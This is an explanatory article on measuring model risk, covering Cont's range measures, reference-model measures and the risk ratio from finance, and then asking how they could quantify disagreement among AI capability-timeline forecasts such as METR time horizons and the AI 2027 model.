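Cont's main example compares two very different models of an asset's price. In the first, the price has a volatility of 10% and also jumps, on average once a year. In the second, the price never jumps, but its volatility depends on the date and the current price. Cont adjusted the second model until it gave the same prices as the first for all call options that expire in 0.1 to 1 year and have strikes within 10% of the current price, so those options can't be used to tell the models apart.

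| Contract, expiring in 0.2 years | Model without jumps | Model with jumps | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call, strike at the current price | 3.5408 | 3.5408 | 0 |
| Call that becomes worthless if the price reaches 110 | 2.73 | 1.63 | 1.10 |

The second contract is a barrier option, a common type of made-to-order derivative. A plain call's payoff depends only on the final price, while a barrier option's also depends on the path, because the buyer loses everything if the price touches the barrier. Although the two models match on final prices, they differ on the paths the price takes to reach them. The model without jumps needs high short-term volatility to match the call prices, and Cont attributes the higher value it gives the barrier option to this volatility.

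The gap of 1.10 is 40% of the higher value and 67% of the lower one. Cont concludes that model uncertainty can be as important as market risk, even for ordinary derivatives. The example shows that such a gap is possible but not how common it is, because Cont chose the jump model's parameters and took the "quoted" prices from that model.

Models fitted to real quotes can also disagree widely. Sana Ben Hamida and Cont took about 150 quoted options on the German DAX share index from 13 June 2001 and searched for models without jumps that fitted the prices. Their evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate models and keeps the best, found a whole family of such models. These models disagreed most about volatility in the near future, because the prices of short-dated options depend only weakly on it.

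### Admitting models that fit badly

The entry test has a practical cost. Fitting a realistic model to 150 prices can be very hard, and a model that misses a single quote by a small amount is out. Cont's second measure lets such models in and subtracts their errors:

upper value = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − Σ |C_i − E_Q[H_i]| }

lower value = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + Σ |C_i − E_Q[H_i]| }

μ*(X) = upper value − lower value

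C_i is the market price of benchmark i, so the sum is the model's total pricing error. Suppose a third model values the barrier option at 3.20 but misprices the benchmarks by 0.30 in total. Its value counts as 2.90 towards the upper value and 3.50 towards the lower one. The upper value rises from 2.73 to 2.90, the lower value stays at 1.63, and μ* is 1.27. If the model's pricing errors came to 0.60, its value would count as only 2.60 towards the upper value, which is below 2.73, so μ* would not change.

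The second measure works only if at least one model in the set fits every benchmark exactly. Otherwise, μ* can be negative, which is meaningless for a measure of uncertainty. For example, if the set contains one model with a value of 2.00 and an error of 0.30, the upper value is 1.70 and the lower value is 2.30, so μ* is −0.60. A model that fits exactly has no error to subtract or add, so its value lies between the lower and upper values and μ* cannot be negative.

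Cont suggests that a bank start with a simple model that is easy to fit, even if its price paths are unrealistic, and then add more realistic models without calibrating them fully. The simple model ties the measure to market prices. Each new benchmark can increase the other models' errors, so poorly fitting models lose influence as benchmarks are added. With no benchmarks, there are no errors to subtract, and every model counts in full, however strange its result.

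### Measures around a reference model

Cont's range doesn't use a reference model, but in practice a bank usually has one and wants to know how bad things could be if that model is wrong. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (Barrieu and Scandolo, 2013) proposes three measures for that situation and applies them to risk figures such as Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on 1% of days.

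One absolute measure of model risk is the highest risk figure in the model set divided by the reference figure, minus one. This is the proportion by which the reference figure would have to rise to cover the worst case, and it generalises the multiplier of three to four that bank regulators apply to some internal risk figures. An earlier measure by Kerkhof, Melenberg and Schumacher is the highest figure minus the reference figure, as an amount of money. Dividing that amount by the reference figure, as the absolute measure does, lets a bank compare portfolios of different sizes.

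The relative measure is the distance from the reference figure to the highest, as a share of the whole range:

relative measure = (highest − reference) / (highest − lowest)

The relative measure is 0 if the reference model is the most pessimistic in the set, and 1 if it is the most optimistic. It is also unaffected by changes that have nothing to do with the models. If a portfolio has a reference figure of 10 and a worst case of 30, its absolute measure is 2. Adding 5 in cash lowers both figures by 5 and raises the absolute measure to 4, although the models disagree as much as before, while the relative measure stays the same.

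The local measure is for a reference model that is almost certainly right. It is the limit of the relative measure as the model set shrinks towards the reference model. If the set contains every distribution within a small distance of the reference, the limit is one half under two standard definitions of distance, because small errors could raise Value-at-Risk by as much as they could lower it. Suppose instead that the set consists of the reference distribution mixed with a small share of some other distribution that has the same mean and variance. For a normal distribution and a 1% Value-at-Risk, Barrieu and Scandolo's formula then gives about 0.94, because small errors of this kind can raise Value-at-Risk far more than they can lower it.

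Barrieu and Scandolo also work out the absolute measure for a bank that knows only the mean and standard deviation of its results. If the mean is zero and the reference model is the normal distribution, the 1% Value-at-Risk is 2.33 standard deviations. The worst distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 9.95 standard deviations, so the absolute measure is about 3.3. The measure is 1.65 for a loss that the portfolio exceeds 5% of the time and about 9.2 for one that it exceeds 0.1% of the time. Estimates for rarer losses therefore depend more on the assumed shape of the distribution and less on what the bank has measured.

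Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases at or beyond the Value-at-Risk. In the same example, they find that its absolute measure is about 2.7, compared with 3.3 for Value-at-Risk. This goes against the common opinion that expected shortfall is more sensitive to the choice of model because it depends on the whole tail of the distribution.

### The ratio of highest to lowest

Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, use a simpler measure that needs neither benchmark prices nor a reference model. They run several risk models on the same portfolio on the same day and divide the highest risk estimate by the lowest. A ratio of 1 means the models agree. They include models that banks use daily and regulators accept, because nobody can observe the true level of risk and test the models against it.

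The insurer example from the first section shows how the measures differ. Suppose the insurer has a third model, in addition to its 1% reference model and the 3% rival, that gives a 0.5% yearly chance of the $100 million loss. Suppose also that no quoted price rules out any of the three. The expected yearly losses are then $1 million under the reference model, $3 million under the rival and $0.5 million under the third model.

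| Measure | Calculation | Result | If the third model gives 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cont's range | highest − lowest | $2.5 million | $2.9 million |
| Kerkhof and colleagues | highest − reference | $2 million | $2 million |
| Absolute measure | highest / reference − 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Relative measure | (highest − reference) / (highest − lowest) | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Risk ratio | highest / lowest | 6 | 30 |

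In the last column, only the most optimistic model changes. Cont's range barely changes, because the expected loss under that model was already small, but the risk ratio becomes five times as large. A ratio does not reliably show how much money is at stake when the lowest figure is close to zero.

Danielsson and colleagues applied the ratio to six common methods for calculating a 1% daily Value-at-Risk, ranging from replaying past returns to formulas in which volatility changes over time. For the S&P 500 index of American shares, the ratio averaged 1.76 from 1974 to 2012. Its daily peak was 9.52 during the crash of 1987, 4.73 during the financial crisis of 1998 and 6.74 during the recession of 2007 to 2009. The peak was only about 2 in the recessions of 1980, 1990 and 2001, which did less damage to financial markets. Peaks were higher for single companies, reaching 13.89 for the insurer American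 International Group in the 2007–2009 recession. VoxEU's *Model risk*, a column on the research, says the ratio often exceeds 10 in crises.

Comparing a crisis maximum with a long-run average exaggerates the difference, so the researchers also compared the average ratio in each crisis with the average for the 12 months before it. They used 1,000 random portfolios of the 100 largest American financial companies. The ratio was higher in every crisis except the 1990 recession, and the difference was statistically significant in 1987, 1998 and 2008.

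These results count against Beder's rule that agreement among models justifies confidence. The six methods mostly agreed about JP Morgan's shares before 2008 and then moved sharply apart. The researchers argue that all six became standard because they worked in ordinary times, so they agree in those times. The methods treat sudden shocks differently, which becomes visible only when a shock arrives. A low ratio in a calm year is therefore a poor guide to how far apart the models will be in a crisis, and the models could also agree and all be wrong.

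### A distance instead of a list

All the measures so far require someone to decide which models belong in the set. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, instead start from one baseline model and find the worst result among all the probability distributions within a fixed distance of it. Their distance is relative entropy, which for a list of outcomes is the sum of q × ln(q/p), where p is an outcome's probability under the baseline and q its probability under the alternative. Xu (2013), in *Financial Portfolio Risk Management*, interprets it as the extra information someone would need before preferring the alternative. The calculation takes little computation because the bank simulates the baseline model only once, then gives the bad outcomes more weight, which rises exponentially with the size of the loss. Breuer and Csiszar (2013), in *Measuring Model Risk*,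 use the same idea with a wider choice of distances.

The method can find errors that nobody thought to model, including errors that no change of parameters would produce. However, the user has to choose the distance limit. For the insurer's 1% baseline, a limit of 0.004 allows a loss probability of about 2%, 0.013 allows 3%, and 0.041 allows 5%. Feng, Rudd and colleagues (2018) point out in *Quantifying the Model Risk Inherent in the Calibration and Recalibration of Option Pricing Models* that Glasserman and Xu say little about how to choose this limit.

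Relative entropy also cannot account for outcomes to which the baseline gives zero probability. A model without jumps rules out any price path with a jump, so the distance from that model to Cont's jump model is infinite. A bank with that baseline would never examine the jump model by this method, whatever limit it chose. A large enough limit could still lower the barrier option's value to 1.63, by giving more weight to continuous paths that touch the barrier, but the result would give no sign of jumps. Cont had made the same objection to earlier work on model uncertainty, which assumed that all the models agree on what can happen and differ only on how likely it is.

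Feng and colleagues used relative entropy to measure the risk created by keeping a model up to date. Quoted prices change every day, so banks keep resetting parameters that the model treats as constant. For options on Apple and Google shares, more frequent resetting reduced the errors in fitting each day's prices but increased the inconsistency from one day to the next, and total model risk barely fell. Replacing the Black–Scholes model with a more complicated one, in which volatility is random, increased model risk for a user who wanted protection against nearly all outcomes.

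### Why Cont prefers a range to an average

A bank could instead give each model a probability, update it on the data and average the models' values. The barrier option is worth 2.18 with equal weights and 1.74 with 90% on the jump model. Cont's range is 1.10 in both cases.

Cont's main objection to averaging is that the weights are hard to choose. Nobody has much experience judging how probable a model with jumps is compared with one in which volatility varies at random. Statisticians often use equal weights for lack of anything better, but these depend on how the analyst draws up the list. If the list includes two nearly identical versions of the model without jumps, that model gets two thirds of the weight instead of half, and the average rises from 2.18 to 2.36, while the range stays the same.

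Cont also argues that averaging is justified mainly because it improves predictions, whereas a risk manager wants to know how wrong a value could be. A supporter of averaging could answer that the variance between the models measures this, and Cont gives a formula for it, but the variance also depends on the weights. The standard deviation of the two barrier values is 0.55 with equal weights and 0.33 with the 90% weighting.

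Cont also objected to averaging on computational grounds. In 2004, averaging over complex pricing models took very heavy simulation, and researchers had mostly done it with simple models. This is the weakest of his arguments today, because computing power has become much cheaper.

The last argument is that banks already use something like the range. They average over scenarios to measure market risk but test for model risk by looking at bad cases. Decision theorists have also given formal arguments for judging a choice by its worst case when the probabilities are unknown.

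Cont acknowledges a drawback of the range, which is that taking the worst case amounts to infinite aversion to model uncertainty. Under the first measure, the least plausible model that passes the entry test counts as much as the most plausible one, so a single odd model can set the result. Whoever chooses the model set is therefore still judging plausibility, but can only include or exclude each model. Cont thinks this choice is easier for option pricing than for macroeconomics, because traders have settled on a few standard models for each type of asset.

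## Can the finance measures be computed for AI forecasts?

In Cont's barrier option example, two models give the same price for every quoted call but different prices for a barrier option that isn't quoted. Similarly, two AI forecasting curves can pass through nearly the same measurements of past systems and still give arrival dates years apart.

Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and this time horizon has recently been doubling every four months. An exponential forecast assumes that doublings will keep taking four months, while a superexponential forecast assumes that each will take less time than the one before. The table compares an exponential curve with three superexponential ones.

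| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time taken by the last five doublings | Time until a horizon of one work-year (7 doublings) | Time until about 130 work-years (14 doublings) | Time until an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (exponential) | 20 months | 28 months | 56 months | never |
| 99% | 21 months | 27 months | 53 months | 33 years |
| 95% | 23 months | 24 months | 41 months | 6.7 years |
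| 90% | 28 months | 21 months | 31 months | 3.3 years |

A superexponential curve of this kind becomes infinite because its doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The 100% and 95% curves differ by only three months over the past five doublings. But their dates for reaching a 130-work-year horizon are 15 months apart, and only one ever reaches an infinite horizon.

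The ratio in the first column is the parameter, one of 33 in the AI Futures Project's model by METR's count, that can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. (The project measures the length of a doubling in effective compute instead of months, so a slowdown in chip spending would stretch the dates further.)

### Is growth exponential or faster?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses an exponential curve because, for systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a definite date. METR also rejects the S-shaped logistic curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

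Growth sped up towards the end of that period and afterwards. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forum post on METR's 2026 data, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, or double about every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

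These figures fit both a curve that bends upwards and an exponential that switched to a faster growth rate around 2024. The forum post favours the second reading and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a large share of the companies' compute.

The measuring scale may explain some of the speed-up too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the old trend of horizons doubling every seven months, the best systems crossed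 the 2-to-30-minute range between about 2022 and late 2024, so part of the speed-up in 2024 may come from the scale. The faster growth of 2025 happened above that range and needs another explanation.

Lifland set out the main argument for superexponential growth, which doesn't rest on these data, in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Lifland expects that AI will eventually beat the best human at tasks of every length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential never reaches, and since the change is unlikely to happen overnight, growth should speed up beforehand. Lifland also thinks that longer tasks need fewer new skills. Someone who can complete a 100-year project already has most of the skills needed for a 500-year one, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate skills.

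This is a good argument that growth will speed up at some point, but it doesn't establish when. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether somebody with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a trend to extrapolate. Lifland set the parameter mainly by writing down how hard various jumps in task length seemed, without looking at what the answers implied for the curve, and gave only a little weight to past data. In the project's original model, the probabilities were 45% for superexponential growth, 45% for exponential growth and 10% for something slower. In the newer model, Lifland puts about 90% on superexponential growth.

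If Lifland is right, success rates should fall less steeply with task length as AI improves, so checking for this could help settle the matter. Lifland thought in the interview that this was perhaps not happening yet. A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* found that the trend towards a gentler slope became statistically significant across companies with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but called the trend noisy.

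The dispute became public in 2025, after the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. A critic writing as titotal argued that the forecasting models behind it had very little empirical validation, that no data supported the superexponential assumption, and that the choice of curve was arbitrary. The critic also found mistakes, including a graph that did not represent a typical run of the model.

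Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several of the corrections and paid the critic a $500 reward. They agreed that more validation would be welcome but did not concede the main point. They said that nobody could yet validate a model that included all the highly relevant factors, and they still thought theirs was the least bad one available. Lifland said the updated models gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027, but that someone very confident that growth was not superexponential should give a significantly lower chance, though still above 10%.

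A commenter answered that if a forecast is very sensitive to parameters that the forecaster picks by feel, the forecaster might as well draw the graph by hand. This is a fair complaint about how much authority the graph deserves, but leaving the parameter out amounts to setting it at 100%, which is also a judgment. Someone measuring model spread can include the curves with and without the parameter rather than settle the argument. They do need a reason to stop adding curves, though, because nothing in the argument rules out values of 80% or 70%.

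### Fit to past data

In finance, quoted prices supply that reason. Cont warns that without benchmark instruments, a measure of model uncertainty may range from zero to infinity. This happens in the last column of the table, where the gap between "never" and any date is infinite. AI forecasts have no traded benchmarks, so forecasters need a substitute to use Cont's measures.

Finance has faced the same problem with gas storage. The operator of a storage facility makes money by buying gas when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, so the facility's value depends on daily gas prices. Nobody trades the daily price as a financial asset, so there are no option quotes to calibrate to. Henaff, Laachir and Russo (2013), in *Gas storage valuation and hedging. A quantification of the model risk*, adapted Cont's range to this case. They fitted a price formula to past gas prices, then made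 variants by randomly shifting the fitted parameters by amounts that matched their estimated errors. They kept a variant if its leftover noise passed a statistical test and if it explained the price history almost as well as the best fit. They then valued the storage under 30 variants and divided the range of values by the value under the best fit.

The range averaged about 25% of the storage value. An earlier study of options on several assets, which used variants that matched quoted option prices exactly, found about 3%. Henaff and colleagues tested two price formulas on ten yearly contracts. On simulated prices, the range averaged 34% with the first formula and 18% with the second. For the contract that began in April 2007, it was 94% and 15%, respectively. These figures leave out the disagreement between the two formulas, because each model set contained variants of only one formula.

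This procedure is hard to repeat for AI. The gas study had 16 years of daily prices, while Fithian's data cover 26 AI systems. Shifting parameters by their estimated errors also requires that they were estimated from data. Lifland set the growth parameter mostly by intuition. Kwa describes the assumptions behind METR's eight-parameter model as educated guesses, drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around. Kwa would like to test that model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably not feasible, because the model is mainly about AI automating AI research and there was very little of that before 2025.

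A simpler test would treat measurement uncertainty like a bid–ask gap, and a model would pass if its figure for today's time horizon fell inside the measured interval. But the intervals are wide. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, two forecasts more than 14 months apart could both pass.

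Growth rates make a better test than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That would be precise enough to separate the 100% and 90% curves in the table, whose last five doublings took 20 and 28 months, but not the 100% and 99% curves. The analysis did not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong.

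### Resolved questions

Another substitute is a set of forecasting questions that have been settled. The table gives four recent forecasts of time horizons and the measurements available so far.

| Forecast | Forecast value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, superexponential curve: horizon at 80% success, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 1.5 hours in April 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026: longest horizon at 50% success, end of 2026 | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile: 15 to 40) | about 12 hours by early March 2026 |
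| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026: longest horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Trend fitted to data up to April 2026: horizon without written-out reasoning | above 7 minutes by 2028, 30 minutes by 2030 | probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |

The first forecast was too high. A reader in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noticed this in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, and called the error strong evidence against the superexponential model. Another reader pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on a standard coding benchmark by the end of that month, when the best system had 75%.

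The other three forecasts were too low, or soon will be. Cotra's median for 2026 already felt much too conservative in early March. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters expected a time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of the year and the general public expected 3, so METR's measurement in May nearly reached or passed all three medians before the survey closed. If the horizon has kept doubling every four months since then, it will be about 12 hours by the end of December, more than three times what the experts expected. The fourth forecast concerns tasks that an AI has to solve without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably reached a level that was years away according to the trend.

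A rule that admits models based on their track record would have rated the superexponential model poorly in August 2025 and better a year later. The improvement comes from METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

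The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's data, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the current pace. If internal company work is the benchmark, every model that extrapolates METR's data starts with a large error.

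Supporters of those models can reply that METR's tasks are clean and checkable while office work is messy, so Naam is penalising a forecast for missing something it never described. But people care about forecasts of automating real research, which includes messy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems had to design new evaluations in METR's latest tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

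Another problem is that Cont's penalty uses absolute errors, which would reward overconfidence on resolved questions. An option price is an expectation, so a model with the right probabilities reproduces it exactly. An outcome is 0 or 1, so even a model with the right probability can have an error. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A calibrated model gives 70%, and its error is 0.30 if the event happens and 0.70 if it doesn't, or 0.42 on average. An overconfident model that gives 100% has an average error of only 0.30. Squared errors avoid this, because they average 0.21 for the calibrated model and 0.30 for the overconfident one. Even with squared errors, a single question penalises the calibrated model for uncertainty that it described correctly.

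A model's error is easier to measure over many questions. If a model gives 70% to each of 100 events and about 70 of them happen, the observed frequency takes the place of the price and the error is close to zero. But few AI forecasting models answer that many questions, and the outcomes tend to be correlated because one strong new system can settle a dozen questions at once.

Using outcomes as benchmarks can also make Cont's second measure negative. The measure cannot be negative when at least one model fits every benchmark exactly, but a model fits an outcome exactly only if it was certain and right. Suppose two models gave 60% and 80% to an event that happened, so their errors are 0.40 and 0.20, and they give 20% and 60% to some long-run question. The penalised upper value is 0.40 and the lower value is 0.60, so the measure is −20 percentage points. One fix is to count only the error in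 excess of the best model's. The errors become 0.20 and 0, the upper value 0.60, the lower value 0.40, and the measure 20 percentage points. Henaff and colleagues similarly compare each variant's fit with the best variant's fit instead of a perfect fit.

Short-run accuracy may also reveal little about long-run risk. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the evidence is indirect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study, the answer to even one of the best questions due to resolve by 2030 would have closed little of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. This is unsurprising, because benchmark scores measure how fast AI improves, while much of the dispute is about how dangerous it will be. Resolved questions may therefore help researchers choose among arrival models but be of little use for choosing among models of harm.

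### Prediction-market prices

Prediction market prices are the closest equivalent to the option prices Cont used. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price is an expectation. If it trades at 40 cents, a model that gives the event a 40% probability has no pricing error, and one that gives 55% has an error of 0.15. Bid and ask quotes would work as they do for options.

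Long-dated contracts distort the comparison. Suppose a contract pays out in nine years, the stake earns no interest, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in nine years is worth about 70 cents today, so the trader would pay at most 35 cents for a $1 contract on an event with a 50% chance. Calibrating to the raw price would make every model seem to overestimate the chance of AI arriving. A forecaster can correct for interest, but no correction would make a contract on human extinction usable, because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

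A bank can take an option quote as the correct value because it can trade at that quote today, but a market price for AGI by 2030 may be wrong about AGI. Traders also read the published forecasts, so a model might match the price because its forecast influenced them. Metaculus forecasts have this weakness too, and no money is at stake there.

### Who gets into the model set

In this invented example, a forecaster has found acceptable benchmarks and wants to compute both of Cont's measures. Four models each give a probability that an Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2030, and each has a total error on the benchmarks. A fifth model is added later.

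| Model | Probability | Benchmark error | Probability minus error | Probability plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 35% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| E (added later) | 95% | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

With models A to D, the plain spread is 70 − 10 = 60 points. The penalised spread is 10 points, from 0.40 (the lowest figure in the last column) to 0.50 (the highest figure in the column before it), because the extreme models have large errors and lose most of their influence. Adding model E raises the plain spread to 85 points, although nothing about AI has changed. It also raises the penalised spread to 30 points, because E's 0.70 becomes the new upper value.

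Cont penalizes a model by subtracting one unit of value for each unit of pricing error. This rate follows from the market quotes, because at a lower rate a badly fitting model could push a benchmark instrument's upper value above its own market price. Value and pricing error are both amounts of money, so one can be subtracted from the other. For AI forecasts, there is no rule for how many points to subtract on a question about 2030 for an error of 0.05 on a coding benchmark.

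| Penalty per unit of error | Spread with models A to D | Spread with models A to E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain spread) | 60 points | 85 points |
| 0.5 | 35 points | 57.5 points |
| 1 | 10 points | 30 points |
| 2 | 5 points | 5 points |

At a penalty of 2, model E doesn't affect the result. Summing errors over more benchmarks has the same effect as raising the penalty. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a model whose total error exceeds 1 can never affect the result, and 20 questions with an error of 0.05 each are enough to bring the total to 1. Averaging the errors would keep the model in consideration, so the forecaster's choice between summing and averaging can determine the result.

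The number therefore depends on which models are included and on what terms, so the inclusion rule is the most important part of the calculation. The least controversial rule, which any model spread requires, is that every model must forecast the same event under the same conditions.

A second rule could require a written procedure that others can rerun. This lets them find errors, as the 2025 critique showed, but it would exclude the personal adjustments that Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland make to their calculated dates. Those adjustments may contain their best information.

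A test of fit like the one in the gas study could then remove models whose recent growth rate is clearly wrong. It would keep both the exponential and the milder superexponential curves, since the data do not distinguish between them. Scoring models on resolved questions is a stricter test, though the superexponential model's mixed record over time suggests using many questions and a score that doesn't reward overconfidence. A natural minimum is that a model should do better than a continuation of the current trend.

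Danielsson and colleagues used another rule in their study of bank risk models, which was to include the methods that banks use and regulators accept. For AI risk, this would mean including the forecasts that governments, funders and AI companies rely on. The rule is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but it favours models that resemble each other and leaves out unfashionable models that may be right.

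The forecaster should choose a rule before anyone computes the spread, because otherwise it is too easy to find fault with whichever model gives the awkward answer. Recomputing the spread with each model left out in turn also helps, because it shows which models' admission is worth debating. In the five-model example, the penalised spread falls from 30 points to 10 if model E is removed and stays at 30 if any other single model is removed. It is therefore worth debating whether E's benchmark error is really 0.25, since at 0.45 or more E would no longer affect the spread.

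## How much of the real uncertainty does the spread capture?

The spread between models doesn't include the range of dates that each model gives around its central answer, so a forecaster who reports the spread as the whole uncertainty leaves part of it out.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose several models each give a probability distribution for an arrival date. Model i has a mean date m_i and a variance s_i² (the average squared distance from its mean), and the forecaster gives it a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to one. The linear pool is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. Drawing a date from the pool is the same as picking a model at random, with probability w_i for model i, and then drawing a date from that model.

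Let m be the weighted average of the mean dates. If the date comes from model i, its average squared distance from m is s_i² + (m_i − m)². The cross term vanishes because deviations from a model's own mean average out to zero. Averaging over the models gives:

total variance = Σ w_i s_i² + Σ w_i (m_i − m)²

The first sum is the average within-model variance, and the second is the between-model variance. The table applies the formula to three invented models with equal weights.

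| Model | Mean date | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared distance from 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2 years | 4 | 16 |
| B | 2032 | 4 years | 16 | 1 |
| C | 2038 | 8 years | 64 | 25 |
| Average | 2033 | – | 28 | 14 |

The pool's total variance is 42, with 28 from uncertainty within the models and 14, or a third, from disagreement between them. Its standard deviation is therefore about 6.5 years. The model spread of nine years depends only on the mean dates. If every model's standard deviation doubled, the pool's would rise to 11.2 years, but the spread would still be nine. If all three mean dates moved to 2033, the spread would be zero, but the pool's standard deviation would still be 5.3 years.

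The same calculation works roughly for the AI Futures Project's three August forecasts of the Automated Coder. Those forecasts have such long tails that a variance in years would depend almost entirely on the 2050s and later, so the logarithm of the waiting time from August 2026 is a better measure. If that logarithm is normally distributed, its standard deviation is the distance between the 10% and 90% points divided by 2.56. With equal weights, the average within-model variance is 1.86 and the between-model variance is 0.17, so the disagreement between Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland accounts for only about 9% of the total variance.

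Adding the within-model and between-model variance can also overstate the uncertainty. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) generalises this split beyond variance and proves that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, by an amount that depends on the disagreement. Suppose two independent causes each shift a date by an amount with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows only the first shift, and the other knows only the second. Each forecast is calibrated, with a variance of 1. The between-model variance averages 0.5, so the pool's variance averages 1.5. But the average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of only 0.5, because it uses both pieces of information.

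This result requires calibrated forecasters, and nobody has shown that long-range AI forecasts are calibrated. The gain in the example also comes from the forecasters knowing different things, but most AI forecasters read the same evidence.

### What economists found

Most economic surveys ask only for a single predicted number, so economists have often used the disagreement between forecasters as a stand-in for their uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1983), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, could test this practice because one American survey of professional forecasters also asked for probabilities. They matched 3,378 probability distributions with the same people's single-number forecasts, for growth in gross national product and inflation from 1969 to 1981.

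The table compares the standard deviation of the point forecasts (disagreement) with the average standard deviation of the individual distributions (own uncertainty), in percentage points.

| Time to the end of the forecast year | GNP: disagreement | GNP: own uncertainty | Inflation: disagreement | Inflation: own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ quarters | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 2½ quarters | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
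| 3½ quarters | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4½ quarters | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Disagreement between forecasts was smaller than the uncertainty within individual forecasts in seven of the eight comparisons. Squaring these figures gives a rough split of the total variance. Disagreement makes up about 17% at the shortest horizon, and 56% for GNP and 38% for inflation at the longest.

The survey respondents may have understated their long-range uncertainty, which would make the spread's share too high at the longer horizons. The uncertainty they reported barely rose with the horizon, although a forecaster with more than a year to go should know much less than one with four months to go. The rising share therefore may not mean that the spread captures most of the uncertainty in forecasts decades ahead.

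Disagreement was also an unreliable guide to changes in uncertainty. The correlation between the two was positive and statistically significant in four of the eight cases, and indistinguishable from zero in the rest. Each correlation used only 10 to 13 annual observations, so this is weak evidence either way. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that the link might even reverse, because when little is known about the future, many forecasters would rather stay close to the others and share a common error than risk an unusual one.

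Lahiri and Sheng, in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (2010), explain what disagreement misses. They split each forecaster's error into a part peculiar to that forecaster and a part caused by future shocks that hit everyone's forecast alike. The uncertainty of a typical forecaster is then:

uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the common shocks

This total applies to a single forecaster, so it differs from the variance of the pool, but disagreement is only one part of both. Disagreement approximates uncertainty better when the environment is stable, because the common shocks are then small.

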